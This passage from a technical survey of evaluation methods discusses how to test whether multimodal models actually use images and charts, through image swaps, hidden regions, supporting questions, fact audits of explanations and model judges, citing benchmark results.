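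Those three models kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. A model may keep its old answer because it relied on the question alone or because it looked at the new X-ray and misread it. As Lotfinia and colleagues point out, the swap difference depends on how accurately a model answers about the replacement X-rays. Gemma's swap difference of 30.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% when "yes" and "no" cases count equally, close to its 63.4% on the original questions that needed the X-ray. The swaps are therefore good evidence that Gemma uses X-rays, but they can't show whether it ignored or misread the X-ray in a given case.

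The replacement X-rays also differ in other ways, such as the medical devices they show, so an answer could depend on a tube instead of the disease. A counterfactual chart avoids this problem because the data can change while everything else stays the same.

Swapping the image is still more informative here than removing it. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the same three models a photograph of a cat, the models either declined each question about a finding or answered "no". Their score then depended only on how many of the questions they answered had "no" as the correct answer.

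For the hiding test, Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 cases, each with one box that a radiologist had drawn around the evidence on an X-ray. Some X-rays had several boxes and so appeared in several cases. Blacking out the box changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the three models' correct answers. Placing a black rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position in the chest, changed between 9.6% and 15.3%, so part of the effect came from adding any rectangle to the picture. A designer who covers part of a chart also needs to test the effect of covering an area of the same size elsewhere on it.

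Two radiologists took a version of this test on 100 of the cases. When a box covered the marked evidence, one changed 38% of the originally correct answers, and the other changed 13%. Both were certainly looking at the X-rays, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model isn't looking at the picture. The rest of an X-ray often contains other signs of the disease, and one of the radiologists considered only half of the 100 boxes accurate.

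A model's confidence can't replace these tests. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. The other models showed the same pattern, probably because an uncertain answer is easier to change.

### Asking about what the model had to see

Supporting questions can help check whether a model read the picture, without any image editing. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds two multiple-choice questions to each of 2,138 items from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista. The perception question asks about something visible in the picture, and the knowledge question asks about a fact or rule that the solution uses. A model gets credit only if it answers all three questions correctly.

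| | Original question | All three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o without images | 53.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o with images | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% |

The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but they still show the effect of the rule. Under the rule, GPT-4o's mirage score fell from 82% to 27%, and its visual gain rose from 12 points to 22. The rule makes the benchmark depend more on its pictures even when the original question doesn't need one. Huang and colleagues judged that 43% of the ScienceQA questions could be answered without the image.

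Most of the drop in GPT-4o's score comes from having to answer all three questions correctly. If its errors on the three questions were unrelated, its accuracy on each type implies that it would get all three right about 28% of the time, almost the same as the actual 30%. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that it guessed on the other items.

If GPT-4o's correct answers came from reading the picture correctly, it should have done better on the perception questions for items it solved than on those for all items. It got 63.3% of the perception questions right for the MMMU items it solved, compared with 63.1% for all MMMU items. The figures were 77.2% and 77.5% on ScienceQA, and 53.6% and 57.3% on MathVista. Either GPT-4o often solved the items in some other way, or the perception questions covered things that the solutions didn't require.

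One of the published examples has the second problem. In a triangle ABC, the lines that halve angles B and C meet at O. Angle A is 110°, and the question asks for angle BOC. Angles B and C add up to 70°, so their halves add up to 35°, and BOC is 180° − 35° = 145°. GPT-4o answered this correctly but then counted five triangles in the figure instead of two. A solver can find the angle without counting triangles or even seeing the figure. The knowledge question is more revealing, because GPT-4o chose the wrong general formula for BOC after using the right one in its original solution.

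A good supporting question asks for a value that the solution has to use. If the original question is how many more tubs the kiosk sold in July than in May, the supporting questions should ask for the sales in each of those months. A model that answers 550 but can't give 1,200 or 650 probably didn't subtract one bar from the other. The designer should ask each question in a separate session so that no question helps the model answer another.

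### Checking the facts behind an answer

A model's explanation can directly reveal that it misread a figure. In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,650 four-option questions about multi-panel scientific figures. They asked 15 models to choose an option and briefly explain it, then checked four facts in the responses to 251 of the questions.

Suppose one panel of a figure is a map that gives each kiosk a color, and another is a line chart of the kiosks' sales. The question is how many tubs the kiosk nearest the pier sold in July.

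| Check | What has to be right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing that the question is about | The blue kiosk is nearest the pier. |
| Condition | The time, treatment or rule that applies | The question is about July. |
| Binding | The link between the object and its evidence in another panel | The blue line shows the blue kiosk's sales. |
| Query | The reading, comparison or calculation | The blue line is at 900 in July. |

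The binding and query checks use the object the model chose, even if that choice was wrong. If a model picks the red kiosk by mistake but finds the red line and reads it correctly, it fails the object check and passes the other three. This separates errors in choosing the object from errors in reading it. If the explanation leaves out a fact, the response counts as incomplete instead of wrong.

Across the 15 models, between 8.42% and 56.64% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, chose the right option about a protein but reported a change of about −10 percentage points where the figure showed −6. The query check had the most errors for every model.

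The last column of the next table estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options produces about three wrong answers for every right one, so the number of lucky guesses should be about a third of the number of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with all four facts right | Correct answers with a factual error | Estimated lucky answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
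| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 19% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.9% | 57.0% | 17% | 15% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 49.8% | 29.1% | 33% | 34% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 57% | 41% |

For four of these six models, the estimate is within three points of the error rate. Guessing could therefore account for many of the faulty explanations, although the totals don't establish that the lucky answers were the ones with faulty explanations.

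When Lu and colleagues required correct facts on a set of 251 questions, GPT-5.4 mini went from two questions behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to about five points ahead. They emphasize the change in ranking, but GPT-5.4 mini already led on the full set of 2,650 questions, by 67.6% to 63.9%. The audit is therefore more useful for showing the size of the gap between the models than for showing which one is ahead.

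Six of the models also answered 247 of the questions without the figures and scored between 30.1% and 34.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the text alone helps fairly little. Even so, some models may not read the figures when they have them. InternVL3.5-8B scored 31.2% without the figures and 36.1% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its correct answers are therefore poor evidence that it read the figures, even on questions that need them.

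Shuffling the options is an easy way to find unstable answers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored about 67% in each of four option orders, but it answered only 48.6% of the questions correctly in all four.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether fixing the stated errors helps. On 57 questions, they told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions mattered, without giving the value. The model then read the value correctly on 42 questions, up from 29. Adding enlarged sections of the figure instead raised the number only to 30. For this model, reading the wrong part of the figure seems to have caused some of the failures.

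### When a model grades the explanation

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge them using human-reviewed records of the correct facts. They don't report the model's rate of agreement with human graders in the main text.

Model judges can miss the errors that such an audit looks for. In the SciFigBench study, people and GPT-4o both graded 120 descriptions of figures. The people found invented content in 30 of them, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30. GPT-4o also graded the blurred-label test, but that was easier because it only had to decide whether a reply admitted a problem, gave a specific answer and matched the expected text.

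Auditing explanations requires showing them to a judge, and a persuasive explanation can make the judge less strict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on the same answers with and without explanations. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36–39% of the time. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) cites related work in which judges preferred detailed responses that conflicted with the image.

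For their benchmark of photographs and videos, Guo and colleagues gave the judge the question, the reference answer and a list of criteria, but withheld the picture so that the judge wouldn't interpret the image itself. Such a judge can't check a detail that the criteria don't cover. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) instead gives the judge the chart and tells it to assign a low score to any step whose number has no identifiable source in the chart, even if the number is right. This could catch more invented details, but it depends on the judge reading the chart correctly.

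A model can also show its evidence by drawing a box around it, and a program can compare that box with one drawn by a person. In an example from *VisProve* (2026), a model correctly answered a question about a chart but drew its box over the neighboring text. The model may not have read the answer from the chart, though a box in an unexpected place can be valid if the same evidence appears twice.

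### Explanations that don't reflect how the answer was reached

Even a perfect judge can only check whether an explanation is true, not whether the model reasoned that way. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and reports that visual evidence often had little influence on models' written reasoning.

Suppose a model picks July as the kiosk's best month because people buy ice cream in summer, then reads the July bar and writes, "July is the tallest bar, at 1,200 tubs." The explanation is true and would pass CrossPanel's checks, but the answer came from the language prior. A model can also read the chart correctly and then make a mistake in its explanation, so a factual error is a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't prove that the model guessed.

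*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates written reasoning into steps that describe the picture and steps that draw conclusions. It uses a model to check the descriptions against the image and compares that model's judgments with people's. This check can locate a false statement in a long explanation, but a true description may still have had no effect on the answer. Models also describe images they never received, and Jiang and colleagues found that some explanations of redrawn charts repeated facts from the original charts.

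Writing out its reasoning can help a model answer correctly, though. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 48.2% when asked for an answer alone and 67.6% when also asked for a brief explanation. Writing the explanation probably accounted for some of the gain. Asking for explanations therefore changes the test, so an audit of explained answers may not apply to a benchmark that asks only for an option letter. The format of the explanation also matters, since the same model scored only 50.6% when it had to state its evidence in four fixed fields.

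### Choosing a check

| Check | What a good result supports | What it can't rule out | Cost in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the evidence | The answer depended on the hidden part | That the change in appearance affected the answer | About 100 hours to confirm 443 blurred labels |
| Swapping the image | The model's answers follow the picture | That they follow some other difference between the images | A few thousand extra runs per system, with existing labels |
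| Supporting questions | The model can read the values it needs | That it answered the original question another way | 4,276 new questions, with two people checking each set |
| Auditing explanations | The stated facts match the figure | That the model wrote them after choosing its answer | Fact records for 251 questions and 3,765 graded responses |

Hiding or swapping the picture gives more direct evidence because it shows whether the model's answer changes when the picture does. Supporting questions and explanations are better for finding out what went wrong, such as whether the model chose the wrong line or misread the right one.

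A designer who has a chart's data can easily combine changing the picture with asking the model what it read. For the multiple-choice question about May, the designer could redraw the chart three times so that each of the other options is correct once, and ask the model to state the height of the May bar each time. A model guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of answering correctly on all four charts. If the model's answers follow the bar but its stated heights don't, its explanations are unreliable. If it answers incorrectly on some of the charts, the stated heights can help show whether it misread the May bar or looked at a different one.
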